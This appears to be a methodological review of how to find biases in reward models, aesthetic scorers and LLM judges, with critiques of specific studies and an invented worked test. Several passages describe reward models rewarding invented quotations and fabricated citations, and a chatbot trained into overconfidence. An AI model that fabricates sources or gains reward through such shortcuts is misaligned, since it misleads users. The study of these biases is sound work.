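These results don't contradict Xu's, since a model can favour one group's photographs without favouring lighter versions of each photograph. But Xu's comparison is a reason to repeat the ranking test with photographs of real people. The Chicago Face Database, which Abdel Magid and colleagues used to build their classifier, contains portraits of people who reported their own race, and a tester could score these portraits directly.

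### Scoring whole collections

*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.2 billion web images that LAION-Aesthetics had already scored, without editing them. It compared the captions of images that reached 6.5, a common threshold for training data, with the captions of the rest. Images whose captions mentioned women passed more often than chance would predict, while those mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people passed less often. This comparison directly shows what the filter keeps, which an experiment on 210 faces can't do, but it doesn't show why. The model's input doesn't include the captions, and pictures captioned "woman" may include more professional portraits.

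The researchers also used LAION-Aesthetics to score two art collections. Of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, only 177 reached the 6.5 threshold. In the other collection, 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a painter of city scenes, reached it, but only one of 762 by Picasso did. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the model is better described as measuring photorealism, and attribute this to its training data, about 60% of which came from a photography competition website.

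Xu cites this conclusion as independent support for a fidelity preference, but the museum's figures fit it poorly. Only 0.2% of the images from the photographs department scored 6.5 or higher, compared with 1.5% of those from European paintings. Sixty of the 177 top images were Japanese woodblock prints, which are far from photorealistic. Subject matter may be a better explanation, since landscapes, city scenes and portraits dominated the high scores in both collections. A tester could separate subject from style by rendering the same street as a photograph, a woodblock print and a cubist painting.

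### Pictures that are meant to be unbeautiful

In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue that preference models penalise ugly, blurred or gloomy pictures even when they match the user's request. They rewrote 300 ordinary captions to ask for features that people usually dislike, such as poor lighting or clashing colours. Generators made one picture from each original caption and one from its rewritten version, and preference models scored both pictures against the rewritten caption.

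HPSv3 gave the picture that better fitted the request a higher score in only 38% of pairs, compared with 57% for HPS v2.1, 76% for ImageReward, 85% for PickScore and 91% for CLIP, which is not trained on human preferences. The argument is strong for HPSv3 but much weaker for PickScore. The published accuracy and F1 scores also imply that the uglier picture was the right answer in nearly every pair, so a model that always chose it would have done very well. Scoring both pictures against both prompts would reveal such a model, because it would also choose the uglier picture when the user asked for an ordinary one.

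In a more controlled test, the researchers generated happy faces, edited them to look angry, afraid or sad, and used prompts that asked for the negative emotion. HPSv3 chose the angry face only 19% of the time. But the happy face was always the original, so a penalty for editing, like the one Xu found in other models, could have lowered the scores of the angry faces. Starting with angry faces and editing them to look happy would distinguish a bias against angry faces from a penalty for editing.

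Guo and colleagues started with 2,928 photographs that had deliberate blur, grain or similar effects, and generated a clean version of each scene. HPSv3 scored the clean versions 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15, even though the prompt asked for the effect. Only the clean versions were generated, so their higher scores could partly reflect the generator's polish. Adding blur or grain to the clean pictures in steps would keep the source constant. HPSv3's training data may have contributed to the bias, since *HPSv3* (2025) reports that its developers used an aesthetic predictor to select the top-scoring 10% of real photographs in each category.

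Mannering and colleagues found a similar conflict between beauty and the user's request. They gave the generator PixArt-α the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted its starting noise to raise the HPS v2.1 score. Another model's estimate of the faces' average attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

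## Stimuli found by search instead of chosen by hand

Every design described so far depends on someone thinking of the right feature to test. RM-Bench varies correctness and style, and Bharadwaj and colleagues chose five habits of chatbot prose. One of the best open reward models often gives higher scores to text with three spaces between words, which few people would think to check. Researchers can avoid relying on their own guesses by having a computer search for stimuli that reveal such preferences.

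### Holding one score fixed

Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, compare models that predict what people perceive by creating a few stimuli on which two models conflict as sharply as possible. They wanted a quicker method than the usual test, which collects human judgements of many images and checks which model predicts more of them. Even with thousands of images, that test leaves almost all possible images untested.

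Their simplest example is a bright square on a darker background. One model says that perceived contrast is the difference in luminance between the two, and the other divides that difference by the luminance of the background. Suppose luminance can range from 10 to 100. Starting from any stimulus, the experimenter holds one model's value fixed and pushes the other's as high and as low as it will go, then swaps the models:

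| Stimulus | Background | Square | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 40 | 20 | 1 |
| Difference fixed, ratio highest | 10 | 30 | **20** | 2 |
| Difference fixed, ratio lowest | 80 | 100 | **20** | 0.25 |
| Ratio fixed, difference highest | 50 | 100 | 50 | **1** |
| Ratio fixed, difference lowest | 10 | 20 | 10 | **1** |

People then say which stimulus in each pair has more contrast. If nearly everyone picks the 10/30 square over the 80/100 square, the difference model is wrong, because it gives both the same value. If people are evenly split on the other pair, the ratio model has passed this test, and the experimenter tries another starting point.

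Wang and Simoncelli used the same procedure on two measures of how much a distorted photograph differs from the original. Mean squared error averages the squared differences between pixels. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches. The procedure starts by adding noise to a photograph. It calculates which change to the pixels would raise SSIM fastest, removes the part of that change that would alter the squared error, and takes a small step in the remaining direction. It repeats this until SSIM stops rising, then does the same to lower SSIM. Finally, it swaps the two measures, raising and lowering the squared error while holding SSIM constant.

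Five people, one of them an author, judged 200 pairs of images made from ten photographs. With light noise, they were guessing. With heavier noise, they agreed much more often on which image looked better when the pair had equal squared error than when it had equal SSIM, which makes SSIM the better measure. But at the highest noise levels, viewers disagreed about which of two images with equal SSIM looked better, although both had obvious flaws, so the average hides opposing preferences, as it did with the rectangles.

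The method can refute a model but can't prove one correct, because if people see no difference, the search may have stopped too early. It also requires models whose response to a tiny change can be calculated, and it may produce very unnatural images. *Group MAD Competition* (Ma et al.) avoided the last problem by selecting pairs from a database of 94,880 distorted images to compare 16 quality models. *I Am Going MAD* (2020) similarly searches a large collection of unlabelled images for those on which classifiers disagree.

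Selection also suits text, because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount. To compare two reward models, a tester could search a million answers for pairs that one model scores equally and the other scores far apart. People's choices between the paired answers would show which model was wrong. Because the answers would differ in many ways, the tester would still need edited versions to find out why.

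### Making two models disagree

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, pushed two models in opposite directions at once. To make an image that model A reads as a 7 and model B as a 3, their program starts with random noise and changes the pixels to raise this score:

$$c = \min\{\,p_A(7),\; 1-p_A(3),\; p_B(3),\; 1-p_B(7)\,\}$$

*p*_A(7) is the probability model A gives to the image containing a 7. Suppose A gives 0.95 to a 7 and 0.10 to a 3, while B gives 0.90 to a 3 and 0.20 to a 7. The four terms are 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.80, so the score is 0.80, above the researchers' threshold of 0.75. At least one model must be wrong about such an image, and the program can make it without being given the correct answer.

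Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 of these images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits. The model that best predicted their ratings learns what each digit looks like and measures how well an image fits. Models trained only to tell digits apart did worse overall, and often assigned high confidence to digits in patterns that were meaningless to people. On the ordinary digits, though, these models predicted people's ratings better than the best overall model did. In a second experiment, 60 people judged small pictures of objects, and a model that combined both kinds of training predicted their judgments best. In both experiments, the average of the other participants' ratings predicted a person's ratings better than any model did.

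*Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) finds sentence pairs where two language models disagree about which sentence is more likely, either by searching a corpus or by repeatedly altering natural sentences. People then judge which sentence in each pair is more probable. The pairs distinguished models that had otherwise seemed equally good at matching people's judgments.

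Preference models with similar agreement rates could be compared in the same way, with two limits. If human votes settle the disagreements, the winner is the model that better matches people's preferences, including their preference for shortcuts. A search for disagreements will also tend to miss shortcuts that both models share, such as scoring longer responses higher.

### Letting a language model propose the biases

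Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, searched for features instead of individual stimuli. They defined a bias as a feature that raises a reward model's score but makes an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, less likely to prefer the answer. They tested an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-V2 model that was then first on RewardBench 2. For each of 20 topics, the search works as follows:

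1. Several language models answer prompts on the topic, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. Another language model compares answers to the same prompt and suggests features that distinguish high scores from low ones. After merging duplicates, the program keeps 64 suggestions.
3. A rewriting model adds each feature to existing answers, and the reward model and the judge compare the new versions with the old.
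4. The program keeps the features that best combine a high reward with the judge's disapproval. A language model proposes four variations of each, and the testing starts again.

Each search tests 320 features, so some will look like biases by chance. The researchers retested the features that passed on new prompts, using rewriting models from three companies, and removed duplicates and features that people would not mind. This left 17 candidates from seven topics. In a final test on unseen prompts, ten held up for both the reward model and the judge with at least two of the three rewriters. Seven failed even after this filtering, which shows why a search needs a final test on fresh data, though this final test was also stricter.

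The preference for extra spaces emerged in answers about politics, after one sampled answer happened to contain a typo:

| Round | Feature | Change in reward | Judge prefers the version with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

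The reward model penalised the first two features, so a search that immediately discarded every penalised feature would never have reached the third. The third is an unusually clean edit because it leaves the words unchanged. The effect appeared in most but not all conversational topics.

The other main finding was that, for questions about events that never happened, the reward model gave higher scores to responses with an invented quotation from a named official. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader bias and tested false details in general. These raised the score by 2.52 points on average. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that corresponds to about 93% of people preferring the invented version, but the judge preferred it only 16% of the time.

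Some of that increase may come from the answer becoming longer and apparently more responsive. In the examples the researchers print, the original answer is often a bare refusal or a single sentence saying that the model can't verify the claim. Adding a quotation makes such an answer much longer, even though the instructions asked the rewriter to keep the length about the same. Adding a true sentence of equal length instead would show how much of the reward was for the falsehood. Incidental changes could also have contributed, because the researchers usually compared a rewrite with the untouched original, whereas RATE compares two rewrites. When they checked the edits, over 90% of the rewrites contained the intended feature in all but one of the 17 cases, and another model could usually guess the feature from the pair.

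The search can miss biases too. When the researchers planted biases in a reward model, the first step found them most reliably if some sampled answers had the relevant feature and others didn't. Later variations can reach rarer features, and five rounds of testing did better than proposing all 320 features at once, but the researchers ran each version only once. The search will also miss any bias that the judge shares. *BiasScope* (2026), which searches for biases in LLM judges, reports that new discoveries level off over successive rounds. This may happen even though other biases remain, because the method can't find biases it is unable to propose.

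### Adding and removing the supposed cause

*RewardExplainer* starts with two answers that a reward model scored differently. A language model suggests a reason for the difference, such as "restates the user's details". A rewriter then adds that feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher one falls.

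Testing both directions guards against a rewriter that improves every answer it edits. Such a rewriter would tend to raise the stronger answer's score too, so a false explanation would fail the test.

Most explanations fail at least one of the two tests. For one reward model, 36% of GPT-4o's suggestions passed both. The researchers then trained a small model to prefer explanations that had passed, which raised the rate to 48%. Across three reward models and three trained explainers, the pass rate ranged from 38% to 48%. In the 48% case, 65% of explanations passed when the rewriter added the feature and 59% passed when it removed the feature. If the two results were unrelated, only 38% would pass both, so the tests seem to detect something in common.

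From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, the researchers identified six possible shortcuts: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's context, mentioning adjacent topics, decisive phrasing and precise statements of uncertainty. The last is easy to mistake for a virtue, but their example adds "with roughly 80–90% confidence" to a plain estimate of 70% accuracy when nothing in the question supports that range.

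They then added these features to rejected answers and trained the reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a test of reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. An equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so the discovered shortcuts account for less than a third of the gain.

### Optimised outputs as stimuli

A reward model's bias toward triple spaces may never matter, because chatbots rarely write them. A developer can find the biases that matter by optimising outputs against the model's score and examining the results. Lamparth and colleagues used this approach to test corrections for length bias.

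One of these corrections, from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), fits a curve of score against length over many answers and subtracts it. An invented example with a straight line shows what can go wrong:

| Answer | Words | Original score | After subtracting 1 point per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question, shorter answer | 100 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Factual question, longer answer | 200 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
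| How-to question, shorter answer | 300 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| How-to question, longer answer | 400 | 3.5 | −0.5 |

Length doesn't affect how the original model scores answers to the same question. The model gives higher scores to how-to answers, which are longer, so score and length are correlated across all four answers. The correction reduces that correlation to exactly zero, but it also makes the shorter answer to each question score one point higher than the longer one, and best-of-N sampling only compares answers to the same question.

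Something similar happened with five real reward models. On a set of general prompts, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when the researchers pooled all the answers. But among answers to the same prompt, it rose from 0.103 to 0.116, and three of the five models switched from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones. The researchers then had each model pick the best of 64 answers. After adjustment for length, the corrected models' picks beat the original models' picks between 48.2% and 51.2% of the time, and the results were significantly worse for two models and better for two. On school maths problems, one model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

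These effects on quality are mostly small, and the researchers used one default setting for the correction without tuning it. They also tested Fein and colleagues' method, which subtracts a direction from the model's internal activity. It reduced the length correlation within prompts for all five models and improved the picks of four. The fifth model's picks won only 46.2% of the time, the worst result of all. Lamparth and Fein worked on both papers, so an independent comparison would be useful.

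When a correction shifts a bias onto another feature, Lamparth and colleagues call it *reward bias substitution*. Their example is the chatbot that became overconfident under a length penalty. It had 3 billion parameters and learned from the same Skywork-V2 model in which Wang and colleagues found the spacing bias. The researchers trained four copies at each setting:

| Penalty per 100 tokens | Average length (tokens) | Stated confidence | Accuracy on open-ended trivia | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions |
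|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 80% | 56% | 61% |
| 4 points | 188 | 82% | 52% | 61% |
| 8 points | 170 | 84% | 41% | 62% |

Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed close to their levels before training, so reinforcement learning alone didn't cause the change. The researchers attribute it to the length penalty discouraging hedges, which reward models already score lower. At the highest penalty setting, a ten-token hedge lowers the total reward by 0.8 points, so removing it raises the total even if the reward model gives the same score with or without it.

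That explanation fits the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, and 15 of those came from the chatbot being wrong more often. The researchers didn't measure whether the chatbot refused more questions or whether the reward model's response to confidence caused the change. The result also comes from one small chatbot and one reward model, and the range for accuracy at the highest penalty is wide, from 29% to 52%.

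Their proof that a fixed test set can't reveal such failures is more general. Suppose a score adds up length, confidence and quality, and a correction removes length. In their simplified model, the resulting changes in the trained chatbot's answers are

$$\Delta\text{confidence} = -\frac{\rho_{LC}}{\beta} \qquad\qquad \Delta\text{quality} = -\frac{\rho_{LQ}}{\beta}$$

Here ρ is the correlation of length with confidence or quality in the answers the chatbot gave before training, and β is how strongly training keeps the chatbot close to its earlier behaviour. The correction improves quality if the chatbot's longer answers tended to be worse, and lowers it if they tended to be better. A tester can't distinguish these cases using the fixed test set, even knowing the true quality of every answer in it.

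For tests by optimisation, the researchers recommend using at least two different chatbots and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as quality. Because a bias could still move to a feature that nobody measures, they suggest using automated searches like that of Wang and colleagues to find more features, then measuring each one in the optimised answers.

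## Combining the designs: controls, sample size and a worked test

A search like that of Wang and colleagues might suggest that an LLM judge rewards ornate wording. Confirming this requires a controlled test, whose reliability depends partly on how many texts it uses.

### Ten essays judged a thousand times

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised experiments that used a handful of words to draw conclusions about language in general. Experimenters allowed for the chance that other participants would respond differently, but not for the chance that other words would give different results. Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, illustrate it with two titles for the same invented finding. In one, a brain region responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run",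 "pay" and "speak". In the other, it responds more to nouns than to verbs, which is a claim about thousands of untested words.

The remedy is to treat stimuli as a *random factor*, meaning a sample from a larger set of stimuli that would have worked equally well. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) shows how to do this with mixed models, which estimate variation between participants and between stimuli together.

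The fallacy is easy to commit with LLM judges because repeated judgements are inexpensive. Suppose a tester makes an ornate version of each of ten plain essays and has a judge score both versions 1,000 times. The average changes in score for the ten essays are +1.4, +0.9, −0.6, +1.1, +0.2, −0.9, +1.6, −0.3, +0.7 and −0.1, so ornate wording seems to add 0.4 points. If the tester treats all 10,000 differences as independent, the standard error is about 0.02 and the effect looks certain. But the effect varies widely between essays. Calculated from the ten essay averages, the standard error is 0.27, and the 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 1.0. The repeated judgements give a precise estimate of the effect on these ten essays but reveal very little about the effect on essays in general.

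A simplified version of the formulas in Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, shows why more judgements don't help:

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2}{mn}}$$

Here *m* is the number of essays and *n* is the number of judgements of each. The effect varies between essays with a standard deviation of τ (0.87 in the example), and repeated judgements of one essay vary with a standard deviation of σ (say 2 points). Increasing *n* reduces only the second term.

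| Essays | Judgements of each | Total judgements | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.27 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.15 |
| 200 | 50 | 10,000 | 0.06 |

Judging 200 essays once each is more informative than judging ten essays 1,000 times. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) similarly warns that, in psychological research on language models, treating repeated answers from one model as answers from independent participants makes confidence intervals too narrow. Moëll's tests on five famous passages had the same fault.

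Correcting the mistake can overturn a finding. Westfall and colleagues reanalysed brain scans of 111 people who had looked at ten angry faces and ten fearful ones. The amygdala seemed to respond more to anger, with a *z* value of 3.3, but the value fell to 0.7 when the analysis treated the faces as a sample of possible faces. In their simulations, ignoring differences between stimuli produced false positives up to 65% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Using every essay in every condition reduces the problem because an essay's general quality then cancels out. The edit can still affect some essays more than others, though. The correction is unnecessary when the stimuli are the whole set of interest, such as the ten single-digit numbers.

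### Matching to within one citation

Loosely matched pairs can mislead even when there are thousands of them. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) studied why chatbots invent references, and registered the analysis plan before querying any model. One experiment tested whether a simple preference model would reward invented references. The model used only the number of citations, their formatting, and how plausible the authors' names and the publication venues looked, so it could not check whether the cited works existed. In 85.8% of 3,600 pairs, it preferred a finished chatbot's answer to one from its base model.

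To find out whether the number of citations explained this, Naboulsi kept only pairs whose counts differed by at most one. The figure fell to 78.8%, so most of the preference seemed to remain after matching. But many of the "matched" pairs compared no citations with one, because the base model averaged 0.09 citations per answer and the chatbot 1.31. Naboulsi noticed this after seeing the data and added a stricter comparison of pairs with exactly equal counts, where the figure was 51.5%.

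The planned placebo had a similar flaw. It compared responses from two stages of chatbot training, and the preference model was supposed to favor neither stage, but models from the later stage cite more. The preference model chose the later stage's response in 64.7% of all pairs and in about 50% of pairs with equal citation counts.

Naboulsi concludes that the preference model rewards more citations and gives almost no weight to how plausible they look. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less secure because 856 of the 904 pairs with equal citation counts were ties, each counted as half a win. In most of these ties, probably neither answer cited anything, so there were no names or formatting to compare. In the other 48 pairs, the preference model chose the chatbot's answer 38 times, or 79%. Matching the counts exactly removed the effect of quantity, but also nearly every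 chance to observe an effect of plausibility. A test of plausibility would need many pairs with, say, two citations in each answer.

A control for length worked better because Naboulsi built it into the prompts instead of selecting pairs afterwards. When asked for citations, chatbots fabricated at least one in about 74% of answers. When the request was for an answer of similar length and didn't mention sources, they fabricated at least one in about 45%.

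### A classifier that cannot follow the argument

A simple classifier can check matched texts for leftover surface differences, as one did for the abstract paintings. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used one on pairs of answers that test whether reward models can identify the answer that suits a particular user. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both answers in each pair, one to meet that user's known wishes and the other to avoid meeting them.

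Ma and colleagues trained two classifiers to tell the two kinds of answer apart. One used only the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of". The other used answer length, sentence length, number of sentences, punctuation and variety of vocabulary. Across three subject areas, the classifiers' accuracy was between 61.4% and 65.0%, which the researchers consider low enough to rule out stylistic shortcuts.

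That is too generous, because guessing gives 50% and several reward models did no better than the classifiers. On arts questions, the function-word classifier reached 65.0%, while a 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model reached 63.2% and two of the three Skywork-V2 models reached about 61% and 62%. Style alone could therefore produce scores like theirs, but this doesn't show that the reward models relied on style, because the classifiers had the advantage of training on the benchmark's own answers. The best model's 75.9% is harder to explain by style alone. The gap is smaller if the classifiers labelled answers one at a time, because under simple assumptions 65% accuracy on single answers corresponds to about 71% when comparing two.

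When a different language model paraphrased every answer, the average accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 points, so they weren't relying on exact phrasing. But a paraphrase can still preserve length, organisation and the amount of detail. The chosen answers were also better in general, with human raters scoring them 4.89 to 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.30 to 4.55 for the rejected ones.

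A trivial baseline is just as useful for checking a study's instruments. Naboulsi's automatic citation checker agreed with 96% of hand labels in a first sample of 50. But a program that called every citation real would have scored 88%, because that share of the citations was real.

### Two hundred essays in four versions

Suppose a university wants to know whether an LLM judge picks the better argued of two essays or the more ornate one. The judge, the readers and all the results below are invented.

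The tester collects 200 short essays by many writers, each defending one conclusion, and changes a single step in each so that the conclusion no longer follows. One essay argues that a town should keep its night bus because the hospital staff who ride it finish work after the last train. In the broken version they finish *before* the last train, so they could take the train home. The change barely affects length or vocabulary.

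Readers then say, without knowing which version they have, whether the conclusion follows and, if not, where the argument fails. An essay stays in the test only if most readers find the planted break and none finds a break in the sound version. Readers need a specific question. In *ReportLogic* (2026), which tests judgements of logic in long research reports, annotators' agreement was 0.37 without guidance and 0.71 with questions written for each case, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

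To vary the wording, a language model rewrites the sound and broken versions in ornate prose of about the same length, giving the usual four combinations of sound or broken and plain or ornate. It also rewrites the plain versions, so that all four share any polish it adds unintentionally. The readers check the ornate versions too, because the rewriting may have repaired or hidden the break. As a placebo, the model makes a second plain rewrite of each sound essay, changing about as many words as the ornate rewrite does.

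The tester trains a classifier that uses only surface features to tell sound versions from broken ones, then tries it on essays it hasn't seen. It should perform at chance on this task but succeed at telling ornate versions from plain ones, since that difference is supposed to be on the surface.

The LLM judge compares each pair of essays in both orders and picks the better-argued essay each time. Each pair goes into a fresh conversation, because an LLM judge's rating can depend on what came before it. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) models such effects for judges that rate a whole batch at once. For the human baseline, five new readers answer the same question about each pair, and no reader sees the same essay twice.

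For each essay, the judge scores 1 if it picks the sound version in both orders, 0.5 if it picks it in only one, and 0 if it picks it in neither. When both versions are plain, it scores 1 on 140 essays, 0.5 on 40 and 0 on 20, an average of 80%. The standard errors in brackets are in percentage points and account for the sampling of essays and, for the human figures, of readers too.

| Comparison | Choice counted | Judge | Readers |
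|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and broken, both plain | Sound | 80% (2.4) | 88% (1.6) |
| Sound and broken, both ornate | Sound | 66% (2.8) | 82% (1.9) |
| Ornate and plain, both sound | Ornate | 71% (2.8) | 42% (2.4) |
| Ornate and plain, both broken | Ornate | 84% (2.2) | 54% (2.4) |
| Plain sound and ornate broken | Sound | 44% (3.0) | 86% (1.7) |
| Placebo and plain, both sound | Placebo | 52% (2.6) | 50% (2.4) |

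This judge can detect a broken argument, but it also favours ornate wording, which readers don't. Rewriting alone doesn't explain that preference, because the placebo result is within one standard error of 50%. Ornate wording also weakens the judge's preference for sound arguments by 14 points. The standard error of that difference is about 3.7 if the two scores vary independently across essays, though the tester should calculate it from each essay's own difference. It is still uncertain whether ornate wording outweighs a broken argument, because the 95% interval around 44% reaches almost to 50%.

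The averages don't show how often the order decided the outcome. In the placebo comparison, the judge changed its choice on 88 of the 200 essays when the order changed. A judge that always picked the first essay would score exactly 50% on every comparison, with a standard error of zero, so the tester has to report reversals separately. *ReportLogic* counts a verdict as correct only if it holds in both orders. Under that rule, this judge's score falls from 80% to 70%. A judge that tossed a coin would score 25% under the rule and 50% on the averages, so each kind of score should be compared with its own chance level.

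### Four kinds of judge

These expected results assume a judge for which a sound argument adds 1.4 points to a Bradley–Terry score, ornate wording adds 0.9, and the two effects are additive. Judges with other effects would produce different patterns.

| Judge responds to | Sound over broken, same wording | Ornate over plain, same argument | Plain sound over ornate broken | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
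| Argument only | 80% | 50% | 80% | Whether it follows the argument or dislikes the altered sentence |
| Wording only | 50% | 71% | 29% | Whether it misses the break or gives it no weight |
| Both | 80% | 71% | 62% | How serious a flaw ornate wording can outweigh |
| Neither | 50% | 50% | 50% | Whether it is guessing, choosing by position or holding preferences that cancel out |

A judge in the first row might be penalising the altered sentence only because it is odd for people to ride a night bus when they could take a train. To check, the tester can put the same sentence into an essay whose conclusion doesn't depend on it, such as one about hospital pay. A judge that follows arguments should then stop penalising it.

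For a judge in the second row, the tester can ask whether each conclusion follows. If the judge finds most of the breaks but still prefers the ornate essays, it detects the flaw but gives it too little weight. If it misses them, it may be supplying the missing reasoning itself. *ReportLogic* suggests this explanation for OpenAI's o3, which was relatively prone to prefer reports in which the researchers had damaged the links between evidence and claims. The tester can also remove the style to see whether it caused the error. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 student solutions that a judge had badly misgraded and rewrote them in a standard format. The judge still badly misgraded 88.9% of them, so untidy presentation was not the main cause.

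The last row is the easiest to misread, because edits that are too weak also produce it. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a small language model wrote one response to satisfy a criterion and another to violate it. A small LLM judge's verdict changed as intended in only 37.7% of 493 pairs, and changed the wrong way in 17.8%. The researchers inspected the pairs by hand, but without a score for human readers on the same task, it is hard to say how much of the failure the judge caused.

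Dycke and Gurevych (2025) face a similar question in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*. They broke the support between results and conclusions in nearly 150 papers and, for comparison, made harmless changes such as switching to British spelling. The broken logic had no significant effect on reviews written by language models. Some breaks are obvious, as when a paper that beat certain earlier methods now claims to beat all of them. Others are subtler, such as an edit that lowers a reported consistency score from 0.907 to 0.807, and a careful human reviewer might not object to that either. In the essay test, the readers' 88% shows that people can see the breaks.

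A judge in the third row should be tested on arguments with breaks of several sizes, from a missing qualification to a flat contradiction, to find how large a break must be before the argument affects the judge's choice more than the wording does.

All four patterns also depend on the model that wrote the ornate versions. The test has 200 essays but only one rewriter, with its own ornate style, and by Clark's reasoning that is a sample of one. Dividing the essays among five or six rewriters would require no extra rewrites and would show whether the judge prefers ornate wording in general or only one model's version of it.
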